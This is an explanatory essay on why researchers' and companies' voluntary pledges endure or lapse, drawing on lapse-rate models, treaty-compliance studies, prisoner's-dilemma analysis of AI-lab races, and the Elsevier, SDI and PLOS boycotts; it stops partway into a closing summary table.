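# What Makes Researchers' Voluntary Commitments Last or Fade

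## What counts as a researcher commitment, and what counts as keeping one

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about the promiser's own future conduct that no law requires. Scientists have pledged, for example, to boycott a publisher, share data with anyone who asks, or stay out of weapons research. Companies and governments make pledges too, and since 2023 the companies that train the most capable AI models have made many, mostly about testing and security. Those who make a commitment are called its signatories. No court will enforce the commitment, so whether it lasts depends on other factors, which political scientists have disagreed about since at least the 1990s.

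In many open letters, scientists request action from others but commit themselves to nothing. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by AI researchers, is a request to the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Requests and commitments often appear in the same document. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) calls on governments to outlaw weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and in the same paragraph the signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Only signers can break that promise, for example by helping to build such a weapon. The pledge's 5,218 signatures are a fair measure of support for the request but a poor measure of the commitment, since many signers may never have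 had the chance to work on a weapon.

### Individuals, companies and states

The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed that pledge by July 2018. Google DeepMind signed it, and so did its co-founder Demis Hassabis as an individual. The wording is the same for both, but an engineer who changes employer takes a personal promise along, while a company's promise passes to whoever runs the company next.

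A company also has a continuing legal identity and publishes policies that an outsider can compare from year to year. Individuals change jobs, retire and lose touch, so any study of them will have many unknown outcomes. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) followed up signatories of a boycott of the publisher Elsevier. They could not identify 21% and found no publications by another 19%, so the share who had gone back to Elsevier was 23% of everyone they looked for but 38% of those who had published anything. States have continuity, as companies do, but their promises to one another are often political commitments, which international law does not make binding, and an election can bring to power people who opposed the promise.

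Comparing the three groups can show whether promises with a certain feature, such as a deadline or an outside checker, tend to last longer in all of them. The groups' records and burdens are too unequal to show whether companies or scientists are more faithful to their promises. A company can assign a team to keep a promise, while a chemist who gives up a prestigious journal bears the consequences in their own career.

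### The fates of a commitment

"Kept" and "broken" do not cover everything that can happen to a promise.

| Fate | What happens | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The signatory does what the text requires when the occasion arises | Success |
| Broken | The signatory acts against a text still in force | Failure, from the date of the first breach |
| Dropped | The text disappears without announcement | Failure of the promise; the conduct needs a separate check |
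| Revised | The signatory openly changes or withdraws the text | End of the old promise; compare the two wordings |
| Expired | The promise reaches an end that its own text named | Success or failure up to that date, nothing after it |
| Never triggered | The situation that the promise covers does not arise | Leave it out |

These distinctions can change a result substantially. In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its operations by about 17% from the 2013 level. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2020 the company's financial statements did not mention the target, and Finnair had set new ones for 2025 and 2045. Dropped commitments like this are common. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020 and found that 88 had missed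 the target, while for 320 the target had disappeared. The failure rate is about 9% if only the misses count, and 39% if the disappearances count too. When a commitment is revised openly, readers can at least compare the old and new texts, as they can with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, which it has rewritten several times since 2023.

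The 16 AI companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024 said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so a company that stops when such a rule takes effect has kept its word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored these companies on 30 indicators, using what each had published by the end of 2024.

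In the same study, 14 of the 16 companies earned full marks for marking AI-made audio and images, but many of them make no audio or image models and so could hardly fail. The distortion is small here, because the eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%. It can be total for a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if enough others join. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that employees promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months once N employees at each leading laboratory have signed. Until then, signers can carry on working without breaking the pledge.

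Some promises require no action until someone asks for something. Medical papers often state that their data are available on request, and readers usually don't know whether that is true. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors who had written statements like this. Of these, 137 replied and 43 said they were able or willing to share, which is 31% of those who replied and 10% of those emailed. Even the 43 are not clear cases of a kept promise, because the team asked only whether the authors could and would share and did not request any files.

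Missing evidence is a separate problem that is easy to mistake for failure. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies a zero for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because they found no adequate public documentation. They acknowledge that a company may protect its weights well but not disclose how, for security reasons. Such a company should be recorded as "unknown" because the public evidence can't show whether it kept its commitment.

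### Lapse rate and survival

Studies follow promises for different lengths of time, and a common scale helps. Let *h* be the yearly lapse rate: of the signatories still keeping the promise at the start of a year, the fraction who stop during it. After one year a fraction 1 − *h* remains, after two years (1 − *h*)², and after *t* years

S(t) = (1 − h)^t.

At an annual lapse rate of 5%, 60% of signatories remain after ten years and 36% after twenty. At 20%, 11% remain after ten. The lapse rate can also be calculated from the fraction S that remains after *t* years, using h = 1 − S^(1/t). For example, a pledge that has lost half its signatories in five years has lost about 13% of its remaining signatories each year.

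All this assumes that *h* stays the same from year to year, and it may not. Giving What We Can is an organisation whose members promise to give 10% of their income to effective charities. It is not a research pledge, but it comes with ten years of records on individuals. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year and about 30% five years on. The curve that fitted the data was

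P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t.

This curve implies a lapse rate of about 25% in the first year and under 4% by the fifth. A constant lapse rate fitted to only the starting and five-year figures would predict 14% still recording after ten years, whereas the curve gives 28%. The curve is what a mixed population would produce, in which, of every hundred pledgers, about 28 go on recording indefinitely, 32 start and then fall away at 48% a year, and the rest record nothing in the first year. Projections from an early average lapse rate will therefore tend to underestimate how many people keep recording in the long run.

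Members may also give without recording it, because the organisation encourages them to report donations but does not require it. However, its surveys of members who recorded no donations found no good evidence that most of them were giving.

### Depth and the selection problem

If almost every signatory keeps a promise, the promise may have changed their behavior, or they may have promised only what they already meant to do.

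*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states tend to choose treaties they can easily keep, so high compliance doesn't show that punishment matters little. Other scholars had drawn that conclusion because states mostly comply with treaties although violations are rarely punished. The paper illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The counts are equally low, and she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras choose their own programmes, and those with little rehearsal time choose easier music, such as Haydn rather than Mahler.

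The difficulty of a promise, or its depth, is how far the promised conduct departs from what the signatory would have done anyway. The 1972 US–Soviet interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it. Good compliance with either agreement is therefore weak evidence that agreements change what states do.

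Deeper promises also take more punishment to enforce. In the paper's model, two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each responds to cheating by going back to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A 5% cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but a cut of more than about 37% does not hold even if the retaliation never ends.

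Downs and colleagues' evidence does not fit their model neatly. They concede that some deep arms treaties made no provision for enforcement, including the START agreement, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40%. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what its arsenal would have been without the treaty. That is a reasonable reply, but it shows the weakness of depth as a concept, because judging depth always requires a guess about what would have happened without the promise.

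AI companies, too, may keep a commitment by doing what they would have done anyway. All 16 White House signatories met the indicator on reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company selling a model wants people to know its abilities. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business practices better. For the giving pledge, Whitfield estimated from donor surveys that only about 33% of pledged donations would not have happened without the organisation, and only 14% among the largest donors. Those estimates rely on donors' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done, and on an assumption about those who did not answer.

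Selection does not rule out a real effect, however. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether states comply because of the legal commitment or the conditions that led them to sign. The test case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, under which countries promise not to restrict payments on their current account, chiefly those for foreign trade. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions; von Stein allowed for selection and put the effect at 13 points. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that an agreement can both screen and constrain. They argued that governments sign when they intend to comply, and that the reputation they stake by signing makes them try harder to resist temptations they had not foreseen.

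To test whether signing changes conduct or only sorts the willing from the unwilling, Simmons and Hopkins paired countries that had signed with countries that had not. The paired countries had imposed restrictions equally often over the previous four years and were similar in wealth, growth and openness to foreign capital, among other things. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be slight or very large, and pairing cannot remove differences that nobody measured, such as a finance minister's resolve. The comparison is still the right kind of evidence, because a gap should open between signatories and their matches only if signing changes conduct, and it should be clearest when the promise becomes unexpectedly hard to keep. The White House study scores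 only signatories, so it cannot distinguish between the two possibilities. The treaty result also does not transfer directly to pledges, since Simmons and Hopkins hold that a treaty stakes more of a government's reputation than a declaration of policy does.

### Five proposed factors

A promise that requires little of its signatories can last without any help. When promises require more, explanations of why some outlive others mostly involve five factors. Precision is how exactly the text describes the promised act, so that a signatory and a critic would agree on whether it had happened. Monitoring is whether anyone checks for breaches, and how likely they are to notice one. The penalty is what a signatory loses if a breach is discovered, whether money, a job or the good opinion of colleagues. Conditionality is whether the promise holds whatever others do or only once enough of them have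 joined. Institutional backing is whether a funder, journal, employer or regulator supports the promise and keeps it going after the first signatories have moved on.

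## Why a signatory keeps or breaks a promise

Each of these factors changes what a signatory stands to gain or lose by breaking the promise. A simple inequality, the keep condition, puts the gains and losses on one scale. A signatory keeps the promise as long as

G ≤ pL + C + V.

G is the gain from breaking the promise, such as the extra salary in a job that the pledge rules out. L is the penalty if others find out, and p is the chance that they will. C is the burden on the signatory's conscience, which remains even if nobody ever finds out. V is the value of the restraint that would be lost because other people might also stop holding back. The decision depends on the signatory's own estimate of each term, so a researcher who wrongly believes that nobody is checking will act on a low p.

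### A worked case

Suppose an AI researcher has pledged not to work on autonomous weapons, and a company that builds them offers a job. The figures in this example are invented and in thousands of dollars a year. The job pays 300 more than the researcher's present one (G = 300). Colleagues will almost certainly hear of the move (p = 0.9), and if they do, the researcher expects to lose consulting work and invitations worth 200 (L = 200). Breaking the promise would feel as bad as losing 100 (C = 100). A few colleagues might follow the researcher's example, and the researcher values the restraint that would be lost at 50 (V = 50). The total expected loss is 0.9 × 200 + 100 + 50 = 330, more than the gain of 300, so the researcher turns the job down.

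The margin is only 30. If the company raises its premium to 600, the researcher takes the job, and better monitoring could not prevent this, since even certain detection would raise the right-hand side to only 350. The researcher also takes the job if the premium stays at 300 but the audience forgets the pledge and L falls to 100, which lowers the right-hand side to 240. An outsider would find this second failure harder to predict, because neither the premium nor the text of the pledge has changed.

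The five factors act on different terms:

| Factor | Term | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | p, and sometimes C | A vague text lets a signatory deny a breach to critics, or to themselves |
| Monitoring | p | More checking makes discovery likelier |
| Penalty | L | A breach costs more once others discover it |
| Conditionality | V | If rivals must join before the promise takes effect, a breach puts their restraint at risk too |
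| Institutional backing | p and L, and sometimes G | A funder or employer keeps checking and penalising after the first audience has lost interest, and may pay some of the cost of compliance |

Because the chance of detection (p) and the loss that follows (L) multiply, a public tracker has little effect if nobody minds a breach. Even a severe penalty has little effect when breaches can't be detected. Pay and competing job offers change the gain from breaking the promise (G), which most of the five factors don't affect.

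### Binding oneself in advance

A signatory who expects to be tempted to break a promise can arrange beforehand to be penalized for breaking it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more is now a bad deal for him. He gains by giving up some of his freedom, because a seller who knows about the bet has to accept the lower price or lose the sale.

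Schelling points out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to it otherwise. Courts don't enforce researchers' pledges, so the pledges usually depend on reputation instead. Reputation works only if an audience knows both what the signatory promised and what the signatory did. When nobody can observe the conduct itself, the parties may have to base the promise on something they can observe, as an employer does by paying sales staff a commission because effort is hard to measure.

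A large audience also makes a promise harder to cancel. The seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet, but if the buyer had bet with many people, paying them all might cost too much. Similarly, a researcher can ask one employer to release them from a promise, but has no practical way to ask several thousand fellow signatories.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, by ensuring that it will suffer later if it backs down, or it can sink costs, by paying for something now, such as moving troops. A biologist who announces in a journal that their laboratory will not make viruses more transmissible has tied their hands. The biologist gives up almost nothing by making the announcement, but it raises L, because colleagues will remember it if the laboratory does such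 work. An engineer who resigns from an AI company in protest and forfeits shares has sunk a cost. The shares are gone whether or not the engineer later joins a similar company, so they do not affect the keep condition, but giving them up is good evidence that the engineer's C is high.

Some acts do both. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) gives the example of mobilising an army, which the state pays for whatever happens and which also improves its chances if war comes. Similarly, a weapons physicist who retrains as an astronomer gives up years of income. Retraining also lowers G, because a weapons laboratory would offer the physicist less as the old skills go out of date.

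### Restraint between rivals

For companies and states, V may be the largest term, since one party's restraint often depends on another's. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" thought slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate, which here means holding back, or to defect, which means racing. If both hold back, each gets the reward R, and if both race, each gets the punishment P. If only one races, that player gets the temptation payoff T and the other gets the "sucker's payoff" S. Because T > R > P > S, a player does better in a single round by racing, whatever the other player does.

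Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower for impatient players, and lower if the game may stop. Suppose that both players hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. Holding back is worth R in every round, and racing is worth T once and P from then on. Restraint can last if

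R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5. If the temptation T rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. In the keep condition, G is the one-round gain from racing, T − R, and V is the future cooperation lost, δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). G and V both equal 2 at the first threshold and 6 at the second.

Laboratory evidence supports the threshold as a minimum. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools experiments from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether play continued, so the experimenters controlled δ. By their fifteenth game, people cooperated in the opening round 17% of the time when δ was too low to sustain cooperation and 53% of the time when it was high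 enough. In their first game, the figures were 34% and 51%. Most signatories of a new pledge are new to the situation, so the smaller first-game gap may be the better guide to their behavior.

A rate of 53% also means that nearly half of experienced players defected when lasting cooperation was possible. One reason is that the threshold leaves out S. A player who doubts the other's intentions has to consider the cost of holding back alone. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate until crossed or to defect always, cooperating is the better choice only when

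δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the first set of payoffs and S = 0, this stricter threshold is 0.6. It rises to 0.78 if holding back alone is disastrous, say S = −4. In the pooled data, 63% of experienced players cooperated above the threshold and 20% below it.

Schelling suggests a way to reduce that risk. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on the condition that the other does too, both will hesitate to go first. If they split the gift into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment. Two AI companies could likewise agree to delay training one week at a time, each confirming the other's delay before starting another week.

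### A race with a finish

The threshold applies when players see each other's breaches, the same players keep meeting, and nobody knows which round will be the last.

People can sustain cooperation without seeing every breach clearly. In several experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, they did so with only an unreliable signal of what their partner had done. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that cooperation in large populations depends on who deals with whom, what they know about each other and which punishments are feasible. If thousands of scientists in a boycott all defected to punish one defector, they would end the boycott, so they have to rely more on L and C than on the threat in the two-player game.

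A known last round is more damaging. Neither player has a future to protect in that round, so both race. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players do not follow this reasoning fully. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the payoffs significantly affect how much people cooperate at first, although they should have no effect if players reasoned this way. Even so, Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation near the end as a hallmark of games with a fixed length.

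Companies may expect an AI race to have a last round even though none is announced, for instance if they think that the first to build a sufficiently capable system will gain an irreversible lead. Suppose that δ depends only on the chance that the race continues for another year. If the chance of a finish within the year rises from 10% to 60%, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.4, below even the lower threshold of 0.5. T probably rises too, because a short sprint could now secure that lead. The winner may never again need its rivals' cooperation, and companies close to a breakthrough have more reason to hide their progress. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

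Danger pulls the other way if a disaster would ruin everyone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of other American AI companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one of their examples, safety advances at half the top speed of development, and a firm's own progress raises its profits at twice the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. The outcome then depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk that would be as costly as the growing risk of a race:

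- Below 0.5 per unit of time, lasting mutual restraint is impossible, because either firm would do better by racing.
- From 0.5 to 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- Above 1, racing whatever happens is no longer stable.

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can achieve it alone. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it races from the start, but only 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and then races.

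Restraint can last under fewer conditions when firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's new models stay secret for six months. If it races in secret while its rival goes only as fast as safety work allows, it gains a lead equal to three months' work at top speed before the rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the time before rivals find out. In their model, however, the race has no finish line and both firms know how dangerous racing is. Real companies disagree about that danger, and one that thinks it is low has little reason to wait.

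### Conscience, habit and turnover

The keep condition treats C as a sum of money to weigh against the other terms, but some people don't weigh it at all. A pacifist physicist, for example, may never compare the salary at a weapons laboratory with anything, because refusing such work is part of who they are.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, measured the effect of a promise in an experiment with 192 students. Pairs exchanged messages, and most students promised to be generous. One student in each pair could then either keep €14 and leave the other with nothing, or keep €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. Before choosing, half of these students moved to a new partner, who did not know about the switch. Among choosers who had made a promise, 73% were generous when they stayed with the same partner, compared with 54% when their new partner had received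 a promise from someone else. Both groups of partners expected about as much, so the difference seems to come from having given one's word to that particular person. For roughly one student in five, this was enough reason to give up €4. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, argue that the students were making informal agreements rather than one-sided promises. If so, the result applies more directly to a pledge among colleagues than to one addressed to the public.

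The experiment is also relevant to executive turnover. Choosers who had made no promise were generous 54% of the time when their partner had received a promise from someone else, and 56% of the time when their partner had received none. If executives behave similarly, a new chief executive inherits the company's reputation, and therefore L, but feels little of the founders' C.

A signatory can keep a promise out of habit, without reconsidering it each time. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 338 people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Those who chose the risky kind in the first round tended to choose it more often later. This is weak evidence for habit, though, because the link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis, and a player's previous move predicted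 little.

Losing belief in the cause can change several terms at once. A signatory who decides that a boycott has failed sees no restraint left to protect, so V falls to zero, and C may turn negative if keeping the promise now seems wrong. Loss of belief can also serve as an excuse for someone who already wants to leave. Schelling notes that a negotiator who gives way needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original commitment. An observer often can't tell such an excuse from a real change of mind.

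### How promises fade

A promise can fade without any single event causing it. In the worked case, suppose the audience loses interest, so L shrinks by 10% a year while everything else stays the same. The right-hand side falls from 330 to 312 after one year and 296 after two, and the researcher then takes the job. Another researcher with C = 250 would keep the promise even with L at zero, because C and V alone add up to 300.

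One breach can also cause others. If enough colleagues leave that V falls from 50 to 10, the right-hand side drops to 290 and the first researcher leaves too, which lowers V for everyone who remains. Similarly, in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round was the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice.

These processes should affect the yearly lapse rate differently. If signatories differ mainly in conviction, the least committed leave first and the rate falls, as it did among the Giving What We Can pledgers. If they start with similar margins and their audience slowly forgets, few lapse at first and the rate rises later. If departures set off other departures, they should come in clusters, often soon after a prominent signatory leaves.

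## How fast researchers' boycott pledges faded

The best measurement of how quickly researchers abandon a promise comes from the boycott of the publisher Elsevier. The campaign, the Cost of Knowledge, began in January 2012 after a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Supporters objected to Elsevier's high prices, its sale of journals in large bundles, and its backing for the Research Works Act, a bill that would have rolled back free public access to research funded by US agencies. Signatories could promise not to publish in Elsevier journals, not to referee for them, or not to do editorial work for them. Nearly 16,000 people had signed by 2016, and over 80% of them had promised not to publish. Thousands of physicists in 1985 and thousands of biologists in 2000 made similar promises, but nobody seems to have counted how many kept them.

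### The Elsevier boycott

For *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms chose two fields, chemistry and psychology, with about 500 signatories each. They used Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and similar sources to compile a list of what each "won't publish" signatory had published. They then compared the date a journal received each paper with the date its author had signed.

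Of the whole sample, 23% had published with Elsevier, 37% had published only with other publishers, and 40% were untraceable or had published nothing. The breach rate among those who had published was therefore 38%. Of everyone sampled in each field, 29% in chemistry and 17% in psychology had published with Elsevier.

Signatories in the middle of the author list may have had little say in some of these breaches, because in both fields the first or last author often chooses the journal. They could have taken their names off the paper, but few people would give up credit for work they had done. Signatories were the sole, first or last author in 54% of cases in psychology and 35% in chemistry. Multiplying these shares by the breach rates gives about 9% for psychologists and 10% for chemists, so the gap between the fields may have more to do with who chose the journal than with weaker resolve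 among chemists. These figures are rough, because someone with several Elsevier papers may have led only one of them.

Other signatories may have broken the promise without knowing it. The journals *Cell* and *Neuron* belong to Cell Press, which was independent before it joined Elsevier, and they don't look like typical Elsevier titles. Some Elsevier journals are also free to read, and a signatory might reasonably have thought the boycott allowed publishing in them.

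The 38% figure may also be too low. The count includes only papers that Elsevier journals had accepted, so it misses signatories whose papers were rejected or still under review. When a paper carried no submission date, Heyman and colleagues gave the signatory the benefit of the doubt, even where a breach was fairly obvious. They also did not check whether signatories had refereed or edited for Elsevier.

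If 38% of signatories lapsed over four years, 62% remained, which implies a lapse rate of about 11% a year (1 − 0.62^(1/4)). If that rate stayed constant, about 30% would remain after ten years. This is only an illustration, because a single count can't show whether the rate was rising or falling. If the least committed signatories left first, as with the giving pledge, more than 30% would remain. The calculation also counts anyone who published even one paper with Elsevier as having lapsed permanently, although they may have resumed the boycott. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2016.

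A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of researchers who never signed. If Elsevier published a fifth of the papers in a field (an invented figure), a researcher who ignored the boycott and published two papers would have a 36% chance of publishing at least one with Elsevier. With five papers, the chance would be 67%. A breach rate of 38% could therefore mean that the promise changed almost nothing or that it kept many signatories away from Elsevier, depending on how much they published.

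Signatories had several reasons to return to Elsevier. Heyman and colleagues describe the boycott as a social dilemma, in which a signatory who keeps publishing in prestigious Elsevier journals while others abstain helps their own career and still benefits if Elsevier reforms. The cause also became less urgent when Elsevier withdrew its support for the Research Works Act in 2012, because people who had signed mainly over the bill had got what they wanted. *Have scientists lost interest again?* (2012) reported in the boycott's seventh week that new signatures had fallen from several hundred a day to about a hundred. *Evaluating the Cost of Knowledge 6 years on*, a supporter's review of the campaign, adds that when editors who favoured reform resigned, they left their journals to people who cared less about it. A signatory who noticed this might have concluded that boycotting was achieving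 little.

Some researchers found the pledge easy to keep. Yarkoni (2016) signed in 2012 and sent no papers to Elsevier journals over the next four years, although *NeuroImage* and *Neuron* were obvious places for his work. The only professional drawback was having to think a little longer, two or three times, about where to send a manuscript. Refusing to referee was no burden, because he already declined about twice as many requests as he accepted and could simply decline Elsevier's. He made two exceptions, both for papers that built heavily on his own work. This is one person's account, and someone who had found the boycott painful would be less likely to write about it. But it suggests that promises not to referee may outlast promises not to publish, since many established researchers receive more requests than they can accept.

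### The Strategic Defense Initiative pledge

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was President Ronald Reagan's programme to develop a defence against nuclear missiles. In March 1985 its head of university research, James Ionson, briefed 240 academics on the work it would pay for. Physics Today reported that within weeks some 2,300 university physicists had signed pledges to refuse the money. At Cornell University, a postdoctoral researcher, David Wright, and a graduate student, Lisbeth Gronlund, led the campaign. In the version the American Physical Society reproduces, signers call the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and "pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They also say they hope to persuade Congress and the public not to support it.

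By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). At Princeton, 75% of the physics faculty signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Kogut, an organiser, later put the total at nearly 7,000, from more than 110 departments, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

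These figures show how many people made the promise, but nobody seems to have published how many kept it. Someone could have compared the signers with the programme's grant holders, much as Heyman and colleagues later checked publication records.

There is better evidence that the programme could find other researchers. In the first months of 1986 it received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund only 10% of them. Even if the pledge had removed half of those proposals, the programme would still have had five for every one it could fund, though perhaps not from the people it most wanted. Gronlund conceded that many people were still willing to do the work. Some were at Cornell itself. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes how the electrical engineer J.R. Shealy used SDI money there to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

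Opinion among physicists helps explain the supply of willing researchers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme, commissioned a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Many physicists who disliked the programme therefore did not object to the research that the signers were refusing to do.

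Many signers probably gave up little. Ionson said that the vast majority worked in fields with no bearing on missile defence. He had an interest in playing down the protest, but if he was right, most signers had no occasion to break their pledge. About 43% of the signers in May 1986 were graduate students, who often work on a supervisor's grant. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a teaching case on research ethics, asks whether it is misleading for a new student with secure funding from elsewhere to pledge to refuse money they never intended to seek. Even a physicist who applied for SDI money had only about one chance in ten of getting it.

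The organisers of a separate letter for government and industrial laboratories asked staff only to urge Congress to limit SDI, not to pledge to refuse its money. Staff there had little control over who paid for their work, so such a pledge might have amounted to promising to resign. The campaign thus asked for a pledge only where keeping it required fairly little sacrifice.

Signing could still put a university researcher's Pentagon grants at risk, even those for work unrelated to missile defence. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told a Senate committee that he was not keen to see the department's money go to people who spoke out against its aims, even for basic research. Because the risk came from signing publicly, quietly breaking the pledge later would not necessarily have removed it.

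Ruina, though deeply concerned about the programme's goals, objected to the campaign on different grounds in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. Ruina argued that academics may rightly judge the merit of one another's research, but that they harm universities when they also press colleagues to choose their work and sponsors according to which causes are just. This is a problem for any boycott by researchers, because colleagues' disapproval is most of the penalty (L) for breaking the pledge. The objection is strongest when the people being pressed have not signed. Those who have signed made their pledge public partly so that others would take it seriously, so they have little reason to complain if a colleague reminds them of it.

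### The Public Library of Science letter

Late in 2000 Harold Varmus, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the biologists Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen wrote an open letter to persuade journals to make their papers free. The NIH had recently opened PubMed Central, a free online library of biomedical papers, but most journals would not contribute. In the letter, which PLOS's *Early History* reproduces, signers pledged that from September 2001 they would publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to only journals that let free archives distribute their papers within six months of publication.

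How much the signers would have to give up therefore depended on how many journals agreed by September. Fewer than 100 of roughly 6,000 biomedical journals did, according to Varmus in *The Art and Politics of Science*, so a signer who kept the promise in full would have had to avoid more than 98% of them. Several publishers called the demands financially unrealistic, Russo reported in *New Adventures in Science Publishing*. They also had little reason to fear a boycott by people who had almost nowhere else to publish.

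On 31 August 2001, the day before the boycott was due to start, the organisers wrote to the 26,000 people who had signed. They acknowledged that the complying journals could not publish all the signers' work (Public Library of Science, 2001). They asked signers to "make every effort" to use those journals and, where that was not feasible, to choose the journal that came closest to the campaign's goal. The organisers also announced that they would start their own journals.

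The organisers made this revision openly, but they made it on behalf of everyone who had signed, excusing thousands of people with one letter. A signer who published in a non-complying journal that autumn could fairly say that the campaign's leaders had allowed it.

People kept signing after the revision. *PLoS plans to publish its own journals* (Hagan, 2001) reported 27,095 signatures on 5 September and 27,205 a day later, and the total eventually reached nearly 34,000. More than 6,000 people therefore signed after the boycott's start date, when they could have seen that most journals had refused. Some may have intended to keep the promise anyway, but many probably signed to support free access to research.

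Varmus recalls that, apart from those who wrote the letter, only a few of the most committed signers felt obliged to keep the promise exactly. Young scientists in particular needed to publish in prestigious journals to advance their careers. Even the founders had trouble when members of their own laboratories, or collaborators elsewhere, wanted to send joint papers to journals that had not complied. Eisen also says in *Time to Overcome Our Fears and Kill Subscription Journals*, published in The Creativity Post, that few signers followed through. Neither gives a count, and both men later ran a publisher they had founded because the boycott failed. Still, they knew many of the signers, and organisers seldom have a motive to understate their own campaign's success.

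If this account is right, most signers never started boycotting, because they did not learn how much they would have to give up until the day the boycott began. An annual lapse rate would be misleading here, since it would imply that they kept the promise for a while and then tired of it.

### What the signers gave up

| Pledge | What keeping it required | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–86 | Refusing grants from one new programme | No count |
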